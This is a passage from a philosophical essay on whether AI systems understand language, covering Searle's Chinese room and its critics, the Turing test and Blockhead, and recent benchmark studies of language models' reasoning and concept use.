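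Searle concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand stories either, since it has nothing that he lacks in the room. Better software would not help, because he could follow its rules and still not understand the stories. He is more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. He says the example gives us no reason to think they do, but he doesn't claim to have proved that they don't.

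### The premises

Searle later set the argument out formally:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, which he calls syntax.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is *about* the election, and he calls this semantics.
3. Syntax is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

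These premises imply that running a program is not enough for a mind. If it were, it would also be enough for mental contents, since minds have them. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would be enough for mental contents, which contradicts the third premise.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) object that that premise carries "90 percent of the weight" of Searle's conclusion, and that he has no right to assume it. They agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they don't think our intuitions can show this. They compare Searle's argument to a possible objection to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have replied that a man who waves a magnet in a dark room produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. Maxwell would still have been right. The room stays dark because the magnet moves too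 slowly, by a factor of about $10^{15}$, to produce visible light.

Searle answers that physicists explained light by the causal powers of the waves, whereas symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the program's next step. The symbols also have no fixed meaning. In the room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window could read them as stock market predictions.

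His answer is weaker than it looks. Unlike a program on a shelf, a running program makes one physical state of the machine lead to another in a definite pattern, and that pattern might be what matters. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so recipes are not enough for cakes. A recipe isn't crumbly, but following it produces a cake that is. Reinterpretation is also harder than Searle suggests. To read a long conversation about hamburgers as a legal game of chess, the bored man would need the kind of contrived translation that could also be used to read a vibrating rock as a game of chess.

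None of this proves the third premise false. But Searle calls it a logical truth, and if there is a serious question about what a running program can produce, he needs an argument for the premise, and that argument has to come from the Chinese room.

### Whether the whole room understands

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the baskets of symbols and the scratch paper.

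Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also finds it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person does not.

But a part can have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart weighs less than a kilogram, though the man weighs more. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, imagines that the memorised program produces a second personality. The man believes in democracy and knows little about China, while the Chinese answers come from a committed communist who knows the country well. The man's own beliefs don't help us predict those answers. When he says in English that he understands nothing, he is describing only his own understanding, not that of the second personality.

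Dyer then applies the case to our own brains. Suppose scientists discovered that a tiny creature operates each of our neurons by following a huge book of instructions, without knowing what it is bringing about. We would hardly conclude that we had never understood English.

Searle considered and dismissed the idea of a Chinese-speaking subsystem. He says the English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which. The man certainly knows no more than that about the symbols, but the dispute is about whether the subsystem does. Searle is right that good answers alone don't prove that it does, and that his opponents often assume it. So neither side has established its case. This is a bigger problem for Searle, who offered the room as a refutation of strong AI, than for someone who thinks only that strong AI may be true.

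### Robots and simulated brains

According to the robot reply, the program lacks contact with the world. If we put the computer in a robot, with a camera to see hamburgers and hands to pick them up, its symbols will mean something.

Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up strong AI as he defined it, because if the robot needs a camera before it can understand, running the program is not enough. That seems right, but most people who want to know whether machines can understand would be content with a robot that did. Searle's only argument that the robot doesn't understand is again that the man inside it doesn't, and the systems reply applies to that argument as before.

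Another proposal is to simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. In response, Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of neurons firing but not the brain's power to cause thoughts. He says that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

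Some simulations, though, do produce what they simulate. Dyer describes a field of people who raise a hand for 1 and lower it for 0, each reacting only to their neighbours according to a rule. Together they can really add two numbers, although none of them knows they are doing so. A good enough simulation of understanding would therefore be understanding if understanding is like addition, but not if it is like rain. Searle would answer that even the addition exists only for people who can read the raised hands as numbers, but the comparison with rain doesn't establish this.

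Searle allowed that things other than brains might think. Martians might do it with a different chemistry, and so might a machine, if it had the same relevant causal powers as a brain. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with microchips that affect their neighbours in exactly the same way. Whitmer thinks Searle would accept that the resulting brain has beliefs, but not that a program simulating the same chips would have any.

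But Searle cannot say which causal powers are relevant. Churchland and Churchland note that brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot, which an artificial mind can presumably do without, just as an aeroplane doesn't need a bird's ability to lay eggs. They cite an artificial retina whose circuits responded to light much as a cat's retina does, without using any of the same chemicals. In their view, we need research to discover which features matter, and can't settle the question with thought experiments like the Chinese room.

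### How we know about other people

We conclude that other people understand from what we observe them do. According to the other-minds reply, we must therefore conclude that a computer understands if it performs as well as they do.

Searle answers that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argues that we can't be attributing just the right behaviour and the right program, because the man in the room has both without understanding. The distinction is fair, but his answer assumes that the room really is a case of behaviour without understanding.

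Elsewhere in the paper, Searle says we attribute beliefs to dogs and monkeys both because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He grants that we would find it "irresistible" to attribute beliefs to a robot that behaved like a person, until we learned that a program explained everything it did. So even for Searle, behaviour is evidence of a mind, though we may later learn something that cancels that evidence.

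Dennett thinks Searle's position is strange. Searle says it is an empirical question whether silicon can produce a mind, but on his account, a silicon device could control a body exactly as a brain does without giving us any reason to think it had a mind. Dennett suggests that the brains of left-handed people might only imitate the brains that produce real thoughts. Asking left-handers would not help, because they would say they had minds either way.

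### What the story leaves out

Searle asks us to imagine a man who looks up some rules and hands back some symbols. This picture greatly understates the work that any program able to hold a real conversation would require. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters and performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A man who did one of these operations every second, without sleeping, would need about 500 years to produce each token.

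In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times more slowly because it is made of beer cans and string. If the fast one takes half a second to catch a ball, the slow one takes nearly six days. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so Dennett is willing to say that only the fast one has a mind. In 1987 he thought that perhaps only living tissue could run the right program fast enough. He cites an estimate that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. At one operation a second, the man in Searle's Chinese room would take 32 million years to do what the brain does in one second.

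Large computers passed that figure long ago, so the point now applies more to the man in the story than to real machines. Speed alone also does not show that the room understands. Searle can reply that the story allows the man to be as fast as we like, and that someone who answers letters slowly may still understand them.

Complexity seems to me the more serious omission, and Dennett stresses it in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). To pass a demanding test, the program would need a huge store of knowledge about the world, the person it is talking to and its own earlier answers. John McCarthy, who favoured the systems reply, likewise assumed in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that the rules must do more than react to key words. When we picture a man shuffling cards, we leave all this out, and then see no understanding in what remains. This is a reason to distrust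 our verdict on the room, but not to think that the opposite verdict is true.

Dennett also suspects that our verdict on the room is really about consciousness. Searle knows he doesn't understand Chinese because he has no sense of what the symbols mean. That is a fact about his conscious experience, and Dennett says Searle never considers whether there could be meaning without consciousness. If understanding has to be conscious, the question is whether a program could be conscious, which the argument about syntax and semantics doesn't address.

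### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used thirst to distinguish three ways of talking about intentionality. If I say that I am thirsty, I report a real desire to drink, which is about drinking no matter what anyone else thinks. He calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. If I say that my lawn is thirsty, I only mean that it behaves a little as if it wanted water. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality, which he does not consider a kind of intentionality.

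On Searle's view, a chatbot's sentences have derived intentionality because people can read them, but it has beliefs only in the sense that a dry lawn is thirsty. He thought we say a door "knows" when to open because our tools extend our own purposes. He considered McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs disastrous for the science of the mind, which is supposed to tell us how minds differ from thermostats. He also thought that if the intentional stance works on thermostats as well as on people, its success can't be evidence of a mind.

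Attributing beliefs predicts far more about people than about thermostats, and attributing them to Dennett's lectern, or thirst to a lawn, predicts nothing new. Searle would say that even a very useful attribution may be false. That is true, but its usefulness is still some evidence for it, and Searle himself found the attribution irresistible for a robot that behaved like a person. Only his argument about programs could cancel that evidence. His division of intentionality into three kinds can't, because we can't tell from it which kind a machine has.

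Dennett denies that anyone has intrinsic intentionality. In *The Intentional Stance* he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama and chooses it to accept a local coin of the same size and weight. The internal state that used to mean "quarter" now means the local coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The state's meaning comes from what people want the machine to do.

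Dennett then asks us to imagine building a robot to keep us alive while we hibernate for several centuries. It has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans we could not foresee, but all its goals derive from ours. He thinks we are in the same position. Natural selection built our bodies and brains as machines that preserve genes, so our meanings derive from what evolution selected our brain states to do.

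One might object that the robot gets its purposes from people who already have some, whereas natural selection has no purposes. But our intentionality must have had an origin, and Searle too believes that brains evolved from things that had none. He would say that evolution gave us intentionality by producing brains with the right causal powers, not by giving us purposes of its own. If Dennett is right, a state can get its meaning from its history and use, and the states of a machine that acquired them through a long process of selection might have meaning just as ours do.

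### Networks whose rules nobody wrote

Searle's original target was a program whose rules people had written. Training a neural network is more like Dennett's process of selection, since nobody decides what its weights should represent. Churchland and Churchland therefore thought the Chinese room argument did not apply to such networks. A network turns one long list of numbers into another, and rule-governed symbol manipulation is at most a skill it might learn.

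Searle replied with a thought experiment called the Chinese gym. He imagined a hall full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one or more units in a network. Together they give correct answers in Chinese, though none of them knows the language. Searle added that an ordinary computer, which does one thing at a time, can compute anything that a parallel network can, so the man in the original room could do the network's computations by himself.

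Searle is clearly right on this last point. Today's language models are programs, and the man in the room could in principle do all their arithmetic, including that used in training. So if the Chinese room argument refutes strong AI, it does so for neural networks too.

The gym is a worse example than the room. Churchland and Churchland point out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so it is irrelevant that nobody in the gym understands Chinese. A gym would also be too small. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each, so a simulation with one person for each connection would need at least $10^{14}$ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They say that if anyone did assemble it, our default assumption should be that it would think. This is the systems reply on a larger scale, and Searle gives the same answer, that such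 a crowd might think, but not *because* of the computation it performed.

Searle said that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. This is plausible for Schank's program, because somebody typed in the restaurant script and knew what each symbol stood for. Training weakens this explanation, because nobody assigned a meaning to the weights of GPT-6 Astra. If its internal states are about anything, that must be because of what it learned from and how people use it.

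### A dictionary in an unknown language

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who accepted much of Searle's argument, asked how symbols could get a meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols they don't know, so they never learn what any of them means.

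His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the world through the senses. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will recognise the first one they see. So only some words need a direct connection to the world, but a system with no such connections can't begin to learn what words mean.

This resembles the robot reply, and Harnad thought he could avoid Searle's answer to it. A camera or an eye turns light into signals, which is a physical process, not a computation. A man matching symbols can do everything a computer does, but he can't do the work of an eye that way. Dyer denies that machines need such devices to have beliefs, and thinks the Turing test remains adequate without them.

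Searle and Harnad also disagree about what the room lacks. Whitmer explains that on Searle's view, a brain in a vat could think about trees without ever having contact with one, because only the brain's internal operation matters. If so, contact with the world isn't necessary for meaning, and the robot example was supposed to show that it isn't sufficient either. People who object that language models have never seen a hamburger are therefore using Harnad's argument, not Searle's.

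### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they talk about, but it is extremely good at statistics. It learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

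The octopus handles small talk well. Then she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, and the octopus can get by with the kind of reply it has seen given to good news. Finally, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the *form* of language can't learn its meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language.

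Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has held up poorly, since chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and catapults. The octopus had seen only the messages between two people, while a language model has seen an enormous number of texts by people who know about bears. But Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. They could say that the octopus wouldn't know what it was talking about even if its advice saved the woman's life, though they would then need a reason other than its behaviour, as Searle did for the man in the room.

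Bender and colleagues described language models in 2021 as "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, answers that we could similarly describe a brain as a system for firing neurons. Almost everyone agrees that firing neurons produce meaning, so we can't tell from a description of a process's lowest level whether the process as a whole produces meaning.

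### Where a model's words could get their reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Most people have never had any contact with an electron, but they can know a lot about what "electron" means from its connections with charge, atoms and current. A model could learn such connections from text. Rapaport classes all relations between words as syntax and reserves "semantics" for relations between words and the world. By that definition, text alone can't supply semantics, but this leaves open how much of understanding consists of semantics in this sense.

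Many models now also learn from images. A photograph of a horse is caused by the horse, so a model that links the word to such photographs has some of the contact with the world that Harnad wanted. Searle would say that the photographs reach the program as more numbers, just as the robot's camera sent the man more Chinese symbols. The contact may also be slight, as GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the library shelf suggests.

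The history of words may also connect them to the world. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that many people have heard only that the mathematician Peano discovered certain axioms about numbers, which Dedekind had in fact discovered earlier. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, not Dedekind, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Models learn from text written by people whose words already referred to things, and that history may be enough for the models' words to refer to the same things.

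Kripke also required each speaker in the chain to *intend* to use the name as the previous speaker did, and whether a model can intend anything is part of the dispute. But if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the man in the Chinese room also refers to hamburgers, because the symbols he hands out have the same kind of history. Someone who reads a Chinese sentence aloud from a phrase book, without knowing what it means, also produces words that refer. So understanding must require more than a connection between words and things.

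Unlike the person with the phrase book, the room can also answer questions, notice mistakes and say the same thing in other words, since Searle assumed from the start that its answers were as good as a native speaker's. If understanding is the ability to use words in these ways, the room as a whole understands. But if understanding also requires being conscious of what the words mean, neither good answers nor reference is enough to establish it.

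## What behavioural tests can show about understanding

Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect and asked what else understanding required. Thirty years earlier, Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine only by its answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person, while both try to be chosen. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He also expected that people would by then "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", in a passage that Rapaport quotes.

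### What passing the Turing test showed

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports games played by 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which one was the person. The 1,023 games analysed had a median length of eight messages.

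The AI systems included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The others were language models, which Jones and Bergen told to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games they also gave the model a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine:

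| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't pick out the person more than half the time. By this standard, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed when given the persona. Inattentive interrogators would also have picked the machine half the time, but the ones in this study could usually tell ELIZA from a person, so they weren't just guessing.

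Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, whereas they would choose a perfect imitation only half the time. So they noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, and mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, though it added no knowledge of the world and even included an instruction to show less knowledge. This makes sense because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their choices by the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

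Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same round. But a few minutes of small talk seldom require much knowledge. The result shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for a human stranger in a short chat, which is only weak evidence of understanding.

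Rapaport points out that three popular claims can't all be true: that anything that passes the Turing test can think, that current language models pass it, and that they don't think. He argues that whether models really think matters less than whether people treat them as if they do. That may be right for social policy, but it leaves open which claim is false.

### Blockhead

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the first claim. His imagined machine, Blockhead, can take part in any typed conversation up to a certain length. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

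Blockhead answers every question sensibly by looking up stored replies, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. The programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible. When a person learns that the corner shop has closed, her answers to many questions change. Blockhead's answers aren't connected in this way. If we change one of its stored lines, only its reply at that point in that conversation changes.

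Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it. His claim is weaker than Searle's, because Searle denied that running any program could be enough for a mind, while Block rejected only one way of producing the answers. A functionalist can agree with Block, since Blockhead's inner organisation is nothing like ours, but a behaviourist can't, because Blockhead is disposed to say all the right things.

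The table would be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}$$

possible conversations of 100 words, and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The machine could manage with fewer entries, since it needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. If the interrogator types half the words, $10{,}000^{50} = 10^{200}$ entries are enough. But even if we could store each entry on a single atom, we would run out of atoms after the interrogator's twentieth word.

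Dennett replied in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that since nobody could build such a machine, we needn't worry about it when we test real ones. Any real system that passes open-ended questioning has to work out its replies from a much smaller store of information. He also thought short questions could test a great deal of knowledge, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", "they" refers to the group. If we change "advocated" to "feared", "they" refers to the committee, and we have to know something about protests and officials to see why.

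Block anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody can build it. A behaviourist could add that an intelligent system must not use a giant table, but that is a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what Block said we needed.

Block and Dennett can both be right, because sensible conversation can be good evidence of understanding without being the same thing as understanding. Suppose gold were the only yellow metal that nitric acid doesn't dissolve. The acid would then be a reliable way to tell whether a yellow metal is gold, but being gold would still mean having 79 protons in each atom.

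Passing a test is stronger evidence of understanding when a system without understanding is less likely to pass. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a program understands, and that a program that understands would pass the test 90% of the time. If programs without understanding pass a hard test only 1% of the time, a pass raises our estimate to 0.90/0.91, or 99%. If they pass an easier test 30% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.90/1.20, or 75%. A lookup table of stored answers would be too large to build, but a simpler trick might handle most of the questions people actually ask.

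### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability or body of knowledge, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may produce an ungrammatical sentence without having forgotten any grammar.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone warns that researchers often compare people and machines under unequal conditions. An image-recognition network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may classify a patch of coloured static as an armadillo. A person would call it static, but that label isn't on the network's list. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's label from a list, the participants did much better than chance.

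Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a similar point about language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). They warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability just because it fails a test or does the task differently from us. For example, some early models seemed worse than people at sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training on the task beforehand. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large models did at least as well as people.

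Success can mislead us too. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to tiny movements people made when his taps reached the right number. Pfungst had changed something that wouldn't matter to a horse that could add. Similarly, to find out whether a *failure* is misleading, we have to remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability we are testing.

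GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much test conditions can affect a score. The benchmark consists of games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness that produced 62.7% treats every company's models alike, while the one that produced 99.9% uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can draw on at each step.

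The model had learned the same things in both tests, so the lower score understates how well it can play with good record-keeping. Whether the higher score overstates its ability depends on how much the added features contribute to that score. Researchers could find out by giving the same features to much weaker models. If those models also scored near 100%, the features would account for most of the high score. If they still failed, it would suggest that the features help only a model that has already learned enough to use them.

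The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing companies' models, and the Foundation uses it for that. But the 99.9% is also relevant to whether GPT-6 Astra can *ever* work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

Exams for people work because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a good examiner can catch the mistake with one question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exams may not work for language models, which could misunderstand things in ways that no person does.

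They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example as right or wrong, and write $f^*$ for the correct interpretation. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding, so any person whose $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ but not everywhere else. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to impress visitors.)

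Suppose only ten yes-or-no examples are relevant to a concept, and two of them form a keystone set, so a person who gets those two right will also get the other eight right. If a machine could interpret the concept in any way, $2^8 = 256$ interpretations would still fit its two correct answers, and only one of them is correct.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When asked to apply a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when writing their own example and 40% when editing one. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

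These rates show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, but they don't show that the models fail in ways people never do. Many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who give a correct definition make mistakes on the same tasks. They only list some errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be lower today.

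They also found that models contradicted themselves. They asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in fewer than 2%.

o3-mini did worse in a second experiment. Each model invented new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and then marked its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected that answer. The models' marks conflicted with their own answers about 31% of the time on average, and o3-mini's did so 33% of the time. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't remove every inconsistency.

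In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme. They say that no human would give this combination of answers, but people who know a rule often break it by accident and admit the mistake when someone points it out. Since GPT-4o could recognise the error, it may have known what a rhyme was and failed to plan its line. Letting it write several drafts before answering could test this.

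### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another way to detect shortcuts is to use a puzzle that can be made longer without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the moves needed, but the method stays the same.

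Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models this puzzle and three others in increasing sizes. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size they began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it went wrong within about five moves in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. The researchers suggest that models have seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles on the web. They conclude that the models have not developed general problem-solving abilities.

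Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Shojaee and colleagues had made a serious mistake. They had marked models down for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote one that worked for 15 disks.

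Output limits can't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. He accepts that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. He also says he ran too few trials for a firm result. Textbooks and websites contain many programs for this puzzle, so a model could write one from memory.

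Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, the model could reliably get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position with each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. So Lawsen was right about River Crossing, but the failures on the Tower of Hanoi were partly real.

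Whether those failures count against understanding depends on their cause. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up over a long task until they tip it into a wrong answer. In the simplest case of their formula, the chance of completing a task of length $c$ without a mistake is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

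where $r$ is a small rate of noise. Because the length is squared, accuracy stays high for short tasks and then falls quickly. The table compares this with a model whose errors on each move are independent of each other. In both cases I have assumed that the model solves five disks 98% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 98% |
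| 6 | 63 | 96% | 61% |
| 7 | 127 | 92% | 21% |
| 8 | 255 | 85% | 6% |

If Raju and Netrapalli are right, adding three disks can take a model from solving the puzzle almost every time to almost never solving it, without any change in its approach. This would also explain why giving it the method didn't help, since its problem was carrying the method out. They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It mostly fitted well, though in one case it failed completely until they changed the task. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models they tested. The results of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because each of their requests needed only a short answer.

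Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size. They assume that a model that really reasons would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would fail suddenly. The table shows why this assumption is unsafe, since accumulating noise can also produce a sudden fall.

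The point at which models fail has also moved quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus and none of 200 hard mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of 50 such Sudokus and 26% of 50 mazes. On 14 of the 23 Sudokus it missed, it reached the output limit before giving an answer. Without those 14, its score is 27 of 36, or 75%. Lawsen's complaint about output limits therefore applies better to these Sudokus than to the original Tower of Hanoi results.

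### When errors count against understanding

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one absurd error, such as mistaking a strawberry in an altered photograph for a toy poodle, would place a system's intelligence far below ours only if intelligence were one-dimensional. If intelligence has many dimensions, the error is just a blind spot. They add that, by the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

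They are right about the case where intelligence has many dimensions, but they concede too much about the case where it has only one. In the item response models described earlier, a system 3 units above a task's difficulty still fails it 5% of the time if the slope is 1, so one error is weak evidence of low ability even on a single scale. Ten failures out of ten would be strong evidence, because a system at that level would almost never produce them. If intelligence were one-dimensional, *reliable* failure at something easy would therefore show that a system ranked low. If it has many dimensions, even reliable failure shows only that the system is bad at that kind of task.

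Errors in one subject may not count against a system's general intelligence, but they can count against its understanding of that subject. Suppose a pupil gets 18 of 20 subtractions right, and the two she gets wrong are the only ones that require borrowing across a zero, as in 503 − 87. She then gets ten more of that kind wrong. Her score of 90% is good, but she doesn't understand how borrowing works. If her two errors had been scattered and she had corrected them when asked to check, we would call them slips.

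Errors count against understanding when they keep occurring under fair conditions and involve something that anyone who understood the subject would get right. It also matters whether the system can correct them. People who see an optical illusion may judge one of two equal lines to be longer, but this doesn't show that they misunderstand length, because they accept that the lines are equal once they have measured them.

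A network that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle is a harder case than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. They cite Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that image-recognition networks respond consistently to patterns in photographs that people can't see. This is a good answer to critics who think the networks' errors are random. But a network that makes this mistake because of an invisible pattern has not grasped what a poodle is, since no such pattern could turn a fruit into a dog. Because the error is consistent, it is stronger evidence against understanding in that domain, even if the network is excellent at sorting ordinary photographs.

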